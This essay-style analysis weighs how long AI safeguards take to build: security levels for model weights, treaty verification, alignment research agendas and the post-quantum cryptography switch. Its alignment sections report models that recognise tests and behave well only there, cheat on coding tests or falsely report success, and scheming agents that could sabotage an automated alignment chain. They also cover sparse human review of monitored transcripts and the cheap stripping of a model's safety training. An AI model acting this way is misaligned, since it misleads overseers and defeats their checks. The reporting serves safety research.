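Security has long lead times for more physical reasons. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) describes what a company would need to reach Security Level 5, meaning protection that could plausibly stop a top-priority operation by the world's most capable state hackers. Companies have to build special facilities, buy suitable hardware and develop new in-house capabilities, none of which they can do at short notice. They also have to approach chip makers years ahead, while the chips are still being designed. The task force behind the standard started in March 2025 and wants this level of security to be possible by 2028 or 2029, which is too late for a SAR in 2027.

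Some lead times are much shorter. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) argues that developers could start building data centers at Security Level 5 today with proven technology. These would protect models that developers have already trained, with fixed software, limited connections and restricted physical access. RAND still calls for detailed design and prototyping, so protection would begin later. The design also doesn't fit the main case that worries Thiergart and colleagues, a company whose AI systems are automating its own research, because that company would need to keep training models, changing code and running experiments.

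Some ways of checking compliance with international AI agreements would also take much longer to prepare than others. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, conclude that most need years of research first. But they think engineers could design and test one promising device, a tamper-resistant processor that monitors an AI chip, in under two years and then fit it to existing chips. Physical inspections could begin immediately if governments allowed them.

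Long estimates may also partly reflect neglect. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) lists technical problems in this field that had received little or no work as of early 2025. One exception, research on this kind of tamper-resistant hardware, received $4.1 million in grants in 2024. An estimate made while few people are working on a problem could fall a lot once governments take an interest.

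It is roughly right that most safeguards take years to prepare in their strongest form, but some weaker versions are available much sooner. Their value depends on whether the safeguard has to be complete before it protects anyone.

### Threshold and incremental safeguards

A threshold safeguard gives almost no protection until it is complete. An unratified treaty binds nobody, and a computer network isn't cut off from the internet while one outside connection remains. An incremental safeguard gives more protection with each piece of work. For example, ten trained evaluators can test some models even if the plan called for forty.

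Suppose a safeguard takes four years to build and AI arrives after two. A threshold safeguard then provides nothing. An incremental safeguard provides half its intended benefit if its benefits grow steadily, and could provide more if its builders do the easiest and most valuable work first. The premise about half-built safeguards is therefore about right for threshold safeguards but wrong for incremental ones.

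Many safeguards reduce some dangers with each step completed but work against others only once every step is in place. Better passwords and staff checks may stop a criminal gang from stealing a model but barely slow an intelligence agency. If the agency needs only one way in, closing half the routes might not halve the risk.

Planners can sometimes redesign a threshold safeguard as an incremental one. In Scher and Thiergart's proposal, inspectors could visit data centers, count the chips and install cameras long before engineers finish any new monitoring hardware. These inspections would mainly show that the chips governments had declared had not been moved. Showing that nobody is using those chips for a forbidden training run is much harder. Still, a treaty that started with inspections and added better methods later would give some protection from the start, provided that governments could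 agree on it quickly.

### What money and AI labor can speed up

Money can buy more researchers, more equipment and several attempts at the same problem. AI labor could help more, since a company can run many copies of a capable model as soon as it has one. Both help most with research, coding and testing, and much less with steps that depend on construction, fixed dates or other people's consent.

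This limits the total saving. Take a safeguard that needs two years of research followed by two years of construction. If AI makes the research ten times as fast, the lead time falls from 4 years to 2.2. Even instant research would leave two years of building work. (Safeguards can hold each other up in the same way when one has to wait for another.)

Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that even superintelligence wouldn't necessarily dramatically speed up the negotiation of new treaties and institutions. People also need time to learn enough to make good decisions, and replacing a political leader or chief executive can take years. The United States holds its next regular federal elections in November 2028, so if a SAR arrives in 2027, voters have already chosen nearly all the elected officials who will have to respond. Legislators can ratify an agreement quickly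 if they support it, but a faster research program won't create that support.

AI labor also has a timing problem, because the most useful AI workers arrive close to the deadline. In its 2026 note, Forethought expects that if companies automate AI research by the end of 2027, people will have little time to use AI workers they can control before superintelligence follows. Even then, purchasing rules or worries about data privacy may keep officials from using that labor. Changing such rules in advance is one fairly easy way for governments to shorten later lead times.

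The note also questions whether funders could find good uses for tens of billions of dollars in the short term, with so little time to start projects and train people. It says a shortage of skilled people would probably be a tighter limit than money.

### More effort after a shock

The five-layer example assumes that people don't change what they do when the deadline shortens. A shock should make at least some of them work harder, and even small improvements would matter. Suppose that after *s* rises to 0.9, extra effort raises each layer's chance of meeting a short deadline from 0.1 to 0.2. The chance of total failure then falls from 53% to 29%, about where it stood before the shock. But each layer would still probably fail, so this is much less reassuring for a plan that needs at least three layers to work.

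Effort can achieve even that only if people have already done enough of the slow work. Thiergart and colleagues want companies to prepare for years so that they can switch on Security Level 5 within six months of deciding to. The think tank IFP proposes a national AI security sprint lasting two to three years, with the White House coordinating defense, intelligence and science agencies. If that sprint started now, it would end between late 2028 and late 2029.

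The safeguards may also compete for the same experts. Lisa Thiergart, for example, is an author of both the security standard and the report on verifying treaties. Governments that tried to speed up every safeguard at once could end up mostly moving the same few hundred people from one to another.

Extra effort can instead go into delaying the deadline. Lifland and colleagues want an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. Because the layers share a deadline, each month of delay gives all of them another month, including the ones that money can't speed up. In the example, lowering *s* from 0.9 back to 0.5 improves the plan's chances in every row of the table. A pause is also a safeguard with a lead time, so it has to start before the deadline it is meant to delay.

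### Evidence that would refute the argument

The argument makes a prediction that people can check. If it is right, most layers will turn out to be late for a 2027 arrival, even though different organizations run them, and the work finished by then will provide little protection. Evidence against it could come from several places:

- Governments or companies build strong versions of several safeguards within about a year of deciding to.
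- Half-built safeguards stop real thefts, treaty violations or dangerous model behavior.
- Lead times fall about as fast as the forecasts did after November 2026, because people work harder or find simpler designs.
- AI automates its own research, but superintelligence takes many more years to arrive.

One safeguard that still works under a shortened deadline could be enough to prevent total failure. In the five-layer example with *s* at 0.9, replacing one layer with one that works nine times in ten under either deadline cuts the chance of total failure from 53% to 6%. A fast safeguard would refute the strong form of the argument only if it could also keep people safe after the other four had failed. Inspectors counting chips could start soon, but they couldn't keep people safe on their own.

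## Alignment research with less time

Alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. It comes closer than chip inspections to being a safeguard that could work on its own, because a superintelligence that shared its developers' goals would have no reason to take control from them, though developers with bad goals would still be a problem. But its lead time is unusually hard to estimate because nobody yet knows how to align a superintelligence, whereas the builders of a secure data center know roughly what they have to build.

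### What each agenda could deliver, and when

Alignment researchers work on at least five broad agendas:

- Theoretical foundations: a mathematical account of how goal-directed systems reason, which engineers could use to design a safe one.
- Full reverse-engineering: working out what every part of a neural network does, so that people can check a model's goals by looking inside it.
- Scalable oversight: ways to supervise models on work that people can't judge unaided, for example by having other AI systems help with the grading.
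- Fixes to current training: correcting known failures such as flattery, deception and reward hacking (getting a high score by cheating on a task instead of doing it).
- Automated alignment research: handing more and more of this work to AI.

The table gives rough guesses at what each could deliver if work continued at about its current scale.

| Agenda | In one year | In three years | In ten years |
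|---|---|---|---|
| Theoretical foundations | Probably nothing usable | Clearer concepts | Possibly a solution, possibly nothing |
| Full reverse-engineering | Explanations of a few behaviors | Better tools, with most of each network still unexplained | Perhaps a direct check on a model's goals |
| Scalable oversight | Better grading of work that people can almost judge | Tested methods for some research tasks | Perhaps supervision that keeps up with superhuman models |
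| Fixes to current training | Fewer known failures in the next model | The same for a few more generations | Little, if later models fail in new ways |
| Automated alignment research | Many experiments on problems with measurable answers | Decades' worth of human work, if people can trust it | Everything above, or a convincing wrong answer |

If the remaining time falls from ten years to two, the first two agendas lose most of their value, while training fixes and automation keep most of theirs. Automation depends on the fixes because the first AI systems to do alignment research will be much like today's models, and only as trustworthy as current training methods can make them.

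### OpenAI's four-year deadline

On July 5, 2023, OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* announced a team that would try to solve the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence within four years. Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, would lead it. OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then.

OpenAI planned to build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human ability and then run it on a vast scale. The team would first need a training method that worked on tasks people find hard to evaluate. It would then automatically search the resulting model for bad behavior and suspicious internal workings. Finally, it would deliberately train some models to be misaligned and test whether its methods detected them. OpenAI said a solution would have to include evidence that convinced other machine learning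 and safety experts.

Timelines probably influenced the deadline, since OpenAI thought superintelligence could arrive before 2030. But they don't explain why OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024, after ten months. Leike resigned that month. *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024) reports that he said he had been disagreeing with OpenAI's leaders about the company's core priorities.

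The team had also been short of computing power. Half a dozen people familiar with its work told Fortune (2024) that it never received anything close to the promised 20%. One said nobody had defined how to calculate the figure, which could have meant 20% every year for four years or 5% a year. By late August, at least eight more researchers had left OpenAI, including cofounder John Schulman, according to a later Fortune (2024) article.

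Superalignment failed without any timeline shock. Its four-year lead time depended on OpenAI funding the work for four years, which it didn't do. Even with full funding, the team would have had little or no slack, because its deadline was July 2027 and the November 2026 forecasts put a SAR in the same year.

### MIRI's turn to policy

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has worked on alignment since about 2003, longer than almost anyone else. In 2023 it made policy and communication its top priorities, aiming for an international agreement to halt progress toward AI smarter than humans. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) explains that it changed priorities because it had become more pessimistic that humanity would solve alignment in time, and relatively more hopeful that governments would agree to stop.

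MIRI's timelines were short. In a fall 2023 poll, its researchers gave a median estimate of nine years until artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly human-level abilities across most kinds of work. MIRI's 2024 strategy update also says that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 made some staff think dangerous AI might need few or no further advances in algorithms.

But MIRI already had short timelines. The bigger problem was how long it thought the research would take. In December 2020, two years before ChatGPT, its leaders wrote that the research program they began in 2017 had "largely failed." Two of MIRI's most senior figures, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, think that people shouldn't attempt alignment at their present level of intelligence, and should find ways to enhance human cognition first. That would presumably take decades. Someone who believed this would want a halt even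 if AGI were 20 years away.

Lisa Thiergart of MIRI disagreed with the change in a footnote to the update, arguing that research was MIRI's greater strength over the medium to long term. Thiergart wanted more technical work that could support safety standards, and didn't expect substantial success with regulation within one to three years.

One reader replied that researchers might solve alignment within ten years, perhaps much sooner. The reader estimated that only 10 to 20 people had tried original approaches, and that many of them shared the same assumptions. Physicists had similarly spent decades looking for the ether, the substance thought to carry light, before Einstein showed that they didn't need it. This is a good reason to keep some people working on theory under any forecast, but not to rely on them, because nobody can schedule such a breakthrough. By December 2024, MIRI (2024)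 was saying that alignment research had gone "far too slowly to prevent disaster."

### Google DeepMind's smaller goals

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how the numbers inside a neural network produce its behavior. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* explains why the company's mechanistic interpretability team gave up on complete reverse-engineering during 2025 and turned to narrower problems on which it could measure progress.

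The team was disappointed with the results of its work on sparse autoencoders, which took up much of 2024. These tools split a model's internal activity into simpler pieces that researchers hope will match recognizable concepts. They were useful for discovering unexpected things inside models, but the team's prediction that classifiers built on them would hold up better on unfamiliar data was mostly wrong. The researchers also think they wasted time measuring how accurately the tools reproduced a model's activity instead of checking whether they helped with real tasks.

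Partial understanding of a model's internals has proved useful. When Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behavior fell to 0%, but the model had also become much better at recognizing tests and behaving well in them. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a pattern of internal activity associated with this recognition, the rate rose to about 8%. They had derived the pattern from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders, which had been developed over years, did no better.

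Timelines were a secondary reason for the change. The team wants its work to be useful within about ten years, and it says it would want quick feedback even if AGI were 20 years away. But it puts extra value on work that would be useful in two to five years, because it thinks AGI could arrive that soon. It now aims to find out within two weeks whether a new research direction is promising.

Some researchers think this is a mistake. One critic, commenting on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin considering only plans that would work within ten years, and complained that everyone in the field seemed to have given up. The team concedes that undirected science might produce the biggest insights and says some of the field should pursue it. Its leader, Neel Nanda, told podcaster Robert Wiblin that the most ambitious version of the project was probably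 dead.

If AI arrives later than expected, the critic's objection is stronger, because there would have been time for slower science. But the team changed direction mostly because its old approach was producing too little, and a later arrival wouldn't change that.

### Training new researchers

Alignment research also needs people who know how to do it. According to Wiblin, mechanistic interpretability grew from a handful of researchers to hundreds in five years. That growth is fast for a scientific field, but five years is much longer than the time left before a SAR in 2027. An American doctorate often takes five years or more, so a student who started one this fall would finish in about 2031.

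People who already have relevant skills can switch much faster. Nanda's team moved to new problems within a year and found that its experience studying the insides of models carried over well. If AI arrives in 2027, nearly all the human work on alignment will come from people who are already in the field or could join it within a few months.

In March 2025, 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, announced that it would focus on helping people make the arrival of AGI go well. Unlike the three research groups, it gave timelines as its first reason, saying that companies could plausibly build AGI by 2030. It also saw a chance to influence AGI before laws and norms became fixed. It planned to do little or no research on careers unrelated to AI, and it called the decision a bet that might fail.

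The forecast behind this bet then moved later. After January 2026, 80,000 Hours' *We’re shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025) replaced "by 2030" with "within the next decade." In a footnote, the organization said it now thought AGI was more likely to arrive between 2030 and 2035 than before 2030, though it gave neither period more than a 50% chance. A few months later, the AI Futures Project's forecasts began moving earlier again.

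80,000 Hours kept its strategy when it changed its expected date for AGI, which seems reasonable because moving people into AI safety in 2025 makes sense whether AGI comes in 2030 or 2035. The date matters more for deciding what those people should do. An experienced engineer should probably take a job now, while a doctorate is mainly useful if there is still time to use it in the 2030s. Starting one makes sense for some students, but not all, since nobody can rule out AGI arriving late.

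### The case for waiting for AI labor

If AI will soon do engineering much faster than people can, it might be a waste for alignment researchers to do that engineering now. Suppose a project needs 24 months of engineering from a human team, and in 12 months AI will be able to do the same work ten times as fast:

- If the team starts now, it does half the work in the first 12 months. AI does the other half in 1.2 months, and the project finishes after 13.2 months.
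- If the team waits, AI does all the work in 2.4 months, and the project finishes after 14.4 months.

A year of human engineering moves the finish date up by only about five weeks. The team might do better to spend that year on work that AI won't speed up as much, such as deciding what to measure or persuading a company to adopt a safeguard.

Some problems are also hard to study before the relevant models exist. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* gives the example of models that reason in strings of numbers instead of words. Detecting deception in such a model could be extremely important, but the team doesn't know what these models will look like and usually recommends waiting in cases like this.

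Waiting is risky because it depends on two uncertain dates, when useful AI labor arrives and when the AI that the safeguard is for arrives. If useful AI labor doesn't arrive for 30 months, the team that started now finishes after 24 months, and the team that waited finishes after more than 32. If AI labor arrives in month 12 and the AI that the safeguard is for arrives in month 14, the team that started now finishes in time, and the team that waited is about two weeks late.

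When timelines suddenly shorten, AI labor arrives sooner, so waiting for it would delay research less. But a faster takeoff would leave less time to use that labor, and a five-week delay could then determine whether a safeguard is ready in time. Teams should probably put off routine engineering but build what AI workers will need on their first day, such as good tests and secure places to run experiments.

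AI can already do some of this research. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) describes research agents built on Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent tried to train away one known failure at a time, such as deception, flattery or giving in to a jailbreak (a prompt designed to get around a model's safeguards). Starting ideas written by people didn't improve the agents' results, which suggests they may not need guidance from experienced researchers on problems of this sort. But the agents had an important advantage, because benchmarks chosen in advance determined whether a fix had worked and nobody had to judge the research itself.

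### Whether people can trust AI labor

For much of alignment research, no such benchmark exists. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) examines a plan similar to Superalignment's. In this plan, people start with AI agents that they have good reason to trust. These agents help to align a slightly more capable generation and estimate the chance that it is scheming, or pursuing a hidden objective. If the estimate is low enough, the new generation does the same for its successor, and the process repeats until it reaches superintelligence.

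The chain fails if the first agents are scheming, because they could sabotage everything that follows. It could also fail because small risks add up across the steps. If each step has an independent 95% chance of going right, the chance that ten steps all go right is about 60%.

Bowkis and colleagues, who work at the UK's AI Security Institute, mainly worry about honest mistakes. Capabilities researchers can usually train a model, measure its performance and try again, but alignment researchers can't safely put a possibly dangerous superintelligence in charge of something important to see what it does. They have to study substitutes, such as honesty tests and weaker models, and judge what the results imply. People are often bad at such judgments, and an AI that learned from their approval would copy their errors.

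Bowkis and colleagues expect mistakes in AI research to be harder to catch than mistakes in human research, for several reasons:

- Training for human approval removes the errors that reviewers notice and leaves the ones they miss.
- AI agents make mistakes that a person wouldn't think to look for. An agent might name a file "scheming_test.py," for example, and so reveal to the model under study that it is in a test.
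- Agents that share the same training will tend to make the same mistakes, so agreement among a hundred of them may be worth little more than one opinion.
- Some correct solutions may rest on arguments that no human can follow.

Current models give some reason for concern. When given impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on the tests 45% of the time by default, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. People can catch most of this cheating today because they can check the code. They would have more trouble catching it in a long report on whether the next model is safe.

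One possible remedy is to train agents on research people can check and hope that their good behavior carries over to research people can't check. Another is scalable oversight, which could break a hard judgment into easier ones. But Bowkis and colleagues point out that existing oversight methods have no good way to combine pieces of evidence that might all be wrong for the same reason.

This objection doesn't rule out using AI labor, but it limits which work can safely wait until AI can do it. AI can take over experiments with measurable results. People need to work out how to judge work without measurable results before the agents are available.

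### The position in late 2026

AI companies are handing over research without having solved this problem. In Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026), in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, researchers at Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, collected what the companies have disclosed. Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. The companies expect AI to be running the whole process, without people, at some point in 2027 or 2028. (Marius Hobbhahn, one of the report's authors, has also written a plan for AI arriving that early.)

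People check very little of what these agents do. Anthropic's automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, and staff read about 50 of them. The monitors flag only one or two transcripts in every thousand, so staff read about one in a million of all transcripts, or fewer. Pistillo and colleagues add that standard alignment tests recently failed to distinguish Anthropic's ordinary models from one that researchers had trained to be misaligned. People still set the overall direction and make the most important decisions, such as whether to release a model.

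Christiano, who once led alignment research at OpenAI, doesn't think the industry is on track. In September, Christiano's *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026) cited "the continued difficulty of alignment" as one reason to fear an irreversible loss of control very soon. OpenAI had predicted that AI might be able to fully automate AI research within 18 months. Christiano thought it could take several months to several years.

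According to Patel, Christiano expects better graders and fixes for reward hacking to help for the next few model generations. But he thinks no single current approach has more than a 50% chance of letting people control a superintelligence, and the main hope is that AI will find the solution during the intelligence explosion. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, summarizes him as giving a 50% chance of disaster if companies go ahead as fast as they can. Mowshowitz also notes that Christiano could have described almost the same dangers in 2016, apart from the dates.

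Using several such approaches together could still be fairly safe if they failed independently. Three independent approaches, each with a 40% chance of working, would give a 78% chance that at least one worked, compared with 40% if all three failed under the same conditions. But the approaches that could be ready by 2027 mostly involve training and testing similar models, often with help from those same models, so the true figure is probably closer to 40%.

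## Protecting model weights and research secrets with less time

Alignment protects people only while someone careful controls the model. *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* (Ladish, 2024) describes how Palisade Research, the nonprofit Ladish runs, removed the safety training from Meta's Llama 2 for a few hundred dollars. Anyone who stole a better-aligned model could try the same, or rush to build a more powerful successor. A pause also depends on security, since it achieves little if a thief can keep developing the newest model.

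### What a thief could take

A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and they hold nearly everything the model has learned. They cost far more to produce than to use. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a RAND report (2024), cites an estimate of $78 million for training GPT-4, while running such a model cost less than half a cent for about 750 words.

Algorithmic secrets are the techniques and know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper to build. According to *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a second RAND report (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, someone who stole two years of improvements could match a model's performance using an eighth of the computing power. Unlike the stolen weights of a single model, these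 techniques would also help the thief build later models.

Model weights are easier to guard than research secrets because they are so big. If a model takes up two terabytes and special hardware lets only one gigabyte a day leave the secure network, copying the whole model out would take about five and a half years. RAND's experts disagreed about whether companies could enforce such limits without getting in the way of legitimate work. But a valuable research idea might fit into a short conversation, and many employees need to know it to do their jobs. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore recommend dividing up information so that few people know all of it.

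This is probably why Lifland and colleagues were surer that China could steal the recipe for a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) than the weights.

### RAND's five security levels

RAND interviewed about 30 experts from AI companies, government and the security industry, and defined five security levels, each by the kind of attacker it should stop. AI 2027's *Security Forecast* lists the typical resources of the stronger attackers.

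| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Typical resources | Independent layers of defense |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | | |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | | |
| SL3 | Criminal gangs and disloyal employees | About 10 experienced people | 2 |
| SL4 | Most ordinary operations by leading state hackers | About 100 people and up to $10 million | 4 |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | About 1,000 people and up to $1 billion | 8 |

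Each level includes everything in the levels below it. A company can't make up for a weakness in one area by spending more on another, because a thief needs only one way in.

The experts mostly agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the top of the scale. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against anyone, while others thought no system could ever seriously hinder the strongest attackers. RAND concluded in 2024 that nobody could yet reach SL5 and that companies would probably need help from national security agencies to get there.

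Brass-Gershovich and colleagues set out a matching scale for algorithmic secrets. To protect its secrets at a given level, a company must first protect its weights appropriately and then add further measures.

### What companies can do quickly

Companies can take some useful steps without building anything. RAND's *One Way to Make AI More Secure* (2024) recommends reducing the number of people with access to the weights, watching for insider threats and hiring outsiders to test the defenses. Companies can also keep all copies of the weights on a few closely monitored systems. For algorithmic secrets, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think most companies could quickly reach the lowest two levels and begin work on the third.

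Even quick steps, such as restricting access to the weights, have drawbacks. Some of RAND's experts wanted to limit access to a few dozen people at most, but others considered this unnecessary or impractical. A partial solution is to give researchers software that lets them use a model without being able to copy it.

Changing how employees behave takes longer than changing their permissions. *Implications of the AI security gap*, a 2025 essay by a researcher at Apollo Research, points out that a security team can't simply announce a new system and expect it to work. Staff would find they couldn't do their jobs and would flood the team with requests for exceptions. The essay also warns against rushing to replace outside software with tools written in-house. Fewer people use the new tools, so their flaws are less likely to be found.

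### What takes years

The draft standard for SL5 by Thiergart and colleagues concentrates on the slow items:

- **Buildings.** Companies need sealed rooms with shielding against electronic eavesdropping, controlled entrances and no wireless devices. Builders should design much of this in from the start.
- **Chips.** AI chips must protect a model even if an attacker controls the computer around them. Nvidia's Blackwell chips fall short, partly because they rely on a separate processor for some of that protection. New security features take chip makers years to develop.
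- **Staff.** Only people with the highest clearance could enter the most secure areas unescorted, and at least two of them would have to be present at all times. Private companies may not be able to vet people thoroughly enough without government help.
- **Supply chains.** Companies have to check their suppliers, and their suppliers' suppliers, and inspect components for tampering. They also have to screen incoming data for hidden attacks, and nobody has a method that works reliably against sophisticated attackers.

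Screening is the hardest of these to schedule because it depends on a research breakthrough. It is also unclear whether companies could still train one model across several distant sites. If encrypted connections between sites are not safe enough, staff might have to carry large amounts of data on physical disks.

Some of the delays have workarounds. For example, instead of waiting for a chip maker to supply new chips, a company could restrict its existing chips to a small set of programs that it has checked very carefully. This would make engineering harder.

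RAND normally recommends that a company get one security level working properly before starting on the next. But if the company needs to move up several levels within a few years, RAND suggests identifying the higher-level measures that take a long time and starting them early. A company that worked strictly in order might reach SL3 on time, then find that it should have ordered its SL5 buildings two years earlier.

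### Estimates for the highest level

RAND's 2024 report says some of this work could take years, but doesn't say how many. Ladish, describing RAND's 2023 interim report, said some of the necessary research might take up to five years, and hoped someone would prove this wrong.

Later estimates are a little shorter or less specific. Nevo, who led the RAND study, wrote in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* (IFP, 2025) that the United States would be "years away" from protecting AI against hostile states even if its security depended on doing so. Nevo proposed a government sprint of two to three years that would build small prototypes before full-scale secure data centers, which would cost tens of billions of dollars. The Apollo researcher thought companies were at least several years from even a minimal version of SL5.

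The SL5 Task Force, whose members include Thiergart and colleagues, is targeting 2028 or 2029 for SL5, which depends on companies doing the preparation. According to its own paper, *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, SL5 will probably come too late for the start of automated AI research on the default path.

These estimates agree fairly well, but they aren't independent. They all use RAND's definition of SL5, and several of the people involved have worked together or consulted each other. None of the estimates is based on a finished example. Two to five years is a reasonable range for planning, though a determined government might finish sooner, and an unsolved research problem could make the work take longer than five years.

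### Where the companies stand

In February 2024, Ladish guessed that most leading AI companies were between SL2 and SL3. In *Security*, a later talk published by the AI safety organization FAR.AI, the speaker estimated that most were near the end of SL2 and on the way to a solid SL3, and thought a few might have started on parts of SL4. Both are personal estimates, since companies don't publish their level. If they are roughly right, the companies made some progress in more than a year but remained well short of SL5, and each level is much harder to reach than the last.

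Lifland and colleagues' warning about China suggests the gap remained in November 2026. In December, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that they had tightened security around their most capable models, but didn't specify which attackers they could now stop.

The companies commit to less than SL5 in their safety frameworks. When Nevo reviewed the frameworks in 2025, Google DeepMind planned only SL2 for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties. That level isn't meant to stop criminal gangs or disloyal employees. OpenAI committed to no concrete security measures for models that made biological or chemical terrorism significantly more likely.

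Anthropic met its commitment to a stricter security standard on time, bringing it into force in May 2025 when it released Claude Opus 4. About a week earlier, it had made the standard easier to meet by narrowing it so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders.

Most such commitments have no date because companies tie them to a model's abilities, as the FAR.AI talk *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security* explains. A timeline shock therefore brings the deadline forward. For example, a company that has promised to reach SL4 before it trains a SAR now has to do so by 2027 if the November forecasts are right, but the work still takes just as long. If the company isn't ready, it has to stop training, break the promise or rewrite it.

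When a company's promise has no date, outsiders also can't tell whether it is behind schedule, so the problem may become obvious only when the model is nearly finished. Companies could fix this by publishing dates for the slow steps, such as ordering secure hardware or finishing a building. Senior security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed to the SL5 standard, but this doesn't commit either company to following it.

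### Arrival in 2027, 2030 or 2035

The table gives the latest date on which a company could start an SL5 program and still finish before a SAR arrives.

| SAR arrives | Program takes two years | Three years | Five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2027 | Mid-2025 | Mid-2024 | Mid-2022 |
| Mid-2030 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2027 | Mid-2025 |
| Mid-2035 | Mid-2033 | Mid-2032 | Mid-2030 |

To be ready for an arrival in mid-2027, even the two-year program should have started 18 months ago. The SL5 Task Force was already working by then, but it has been writing a standard and planning prototypes, which is only part of the work needed. Companies could realistically still finish SL3 and add the quicker parts of SL4.

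Partial security would be worth pursuing because, as the Apollo essay argues, each increase in security reduces the number of groups that can steal a model. A government that stole one would also have its own reasons to keep it from terrorists. But partial security does little about the danger that most worries Lifland and colleagues, because SL3 and SL4 aren't designed to stop a top-priority operation by a major state.

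Hastily introducing very strict security could also harm alignment research. The alignment methods that look most useful under short timelines, such as monitoring and scalable oversight, involve many experiments on the most powerful models. Strict rules would let fewer people use those models and require them to wait for approval before running some experiments. The resulting months of disruption would be manageable with five years left, but could take up much of the remaining time if researchers had only one. The Apollo researcher still thinks companies should accept this disruption.

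A more basic objection is that security may not gain much time. The same essay predicts that if AGI comes soon, other Western companies, and perhaps Chinese ones, could build their own within about a year of the first, although theft would probably help some of them. Perfect protection would then delay rivals by months. This weakens the case for relying on security alone, but those months could be very valuable if the leading company or its government used them to finish another safeguard.

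Planning matters most if a SAR arrives in 2030. A two- or three-year program started in early 2027 would finish in time, but a three-year program started in 2028 would not. The five-year program would already finish too late unless some of the work since 2025 counts toward it.

If a SAR arrives in 2035, companies have until at least 2030 to start. Preparing now would waste some money, and some of the hardware would be out of date before they needed it, but they wouldn't have to work under the strictest rules in the meantime. Nevo recommends developing the tools for SL5 now and deciding later whether to use them, which doesn't itself slow AI research. This seems best for all three dates. Putting off the buildings and chips because 2035 seemed likely would be a worse mistake if companies then learned in 2028 that the date had moved to 2030.

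### The switch to quantum-resistant cryptography

The internet's main systems for encrypting data and proving identity rely on math problems that a large quantum computer could solve. Post-quantum cryptography instead uses problems that such computers probably can't solve. Governments had planned a slow changeover. In 2022, the White House aimed to remove as much of the risk as feasible by 2035. In November 2024, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets US cryptography standards, proposed banning the vulnerable algorithms after 2035.

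AI then changed the schedule without a quantum computer. While testing unreleased models, researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI separately found mathematical weaknesses in some cryptography now in use. On December 2, 2026, the US government urged everyone to switch to post-quantum cryptography faster. *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026), which Anthropic issued with seven other technology companies, supported the call but set no deadline.

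Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI set a deadline for their own switch, which had been "several years out." In a statement published by Anthropic (2026), they promised to complete it by the end of June 2027, and sooner for critical systems. That leaves less than seven months. If "several years" meant three, they cut the available time by about four-fifths.

They could do this because much of the slow work was already done. NIST had published its first post-quantum standards in August 2024, after a selection process of about eight years. Willison (2026) quotes the cryptographer Matthew Green, who wrote in July that the transition was already under way and that there could hardly have been a better time for AI to become good at breaking cryptography. The two companies also control their own systems, so they can assign engineers to the work without negotiating a treaty or waiting for a new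 law.

The old schedule probably also included a lot of slack. When a task isn't urgent, organizations tend to fit it around other work and replace equipment only when it wears out. As with treaty verification, part of the stated lead time for SL5 may reflect neglect, especially for staff vetting and software. Neglect is less likely to explain the lead time for chips, which somebody has to design and manufacture before companies can buy them.

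The switch will be harder to speed up across the rest of the internet. Banks, hospitals and governments have to find every place where they use the old algorithms, and many depend on suppliers to update their products. The eight companies offered to help other organizations switch, but those organizations have to make the change themselves. Switching also can't protect encrypted data that somebody has already copied.

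So far, the new deadline is only a promise. If Anthropic and OpenAI meet it, they will show that AI companies can shorten a security program from years to months when the design is ready and the danger is clear. SL5 doesn't yet have a finished design, and reaching it may now take extra work, because the draft standard relies on encrypted links between secure sites, and those links will need cryptography that the new discoveries don't affect.

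## Negotiating an international agreement with less time

Anthropic and OpenAI could set a seven-month deadline for changing their own cryptography because they didn't need a foreign government's permission. An international agreement needs the consent of governments that distrust each other, and hiring more engineers won't produce that consent. *AI 2040* depends on such an agreement between the United States and China, as does any pause that companies in both countries would have to join.

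### The stages of a treaty

A treaty that limits a dangerous technology usually goes through six stages:

1. Governments agree that there is a problem they can't solve alone.
2. They bargain over who has to do what.
3. Experts design verification, meaning ways to check that countries are complying.
4. Governments sign the text.
5. Countries ratify it, and it becomes binding once enough of them have done so.
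6. An inspecting body hires staff, buys equipment and starts work.

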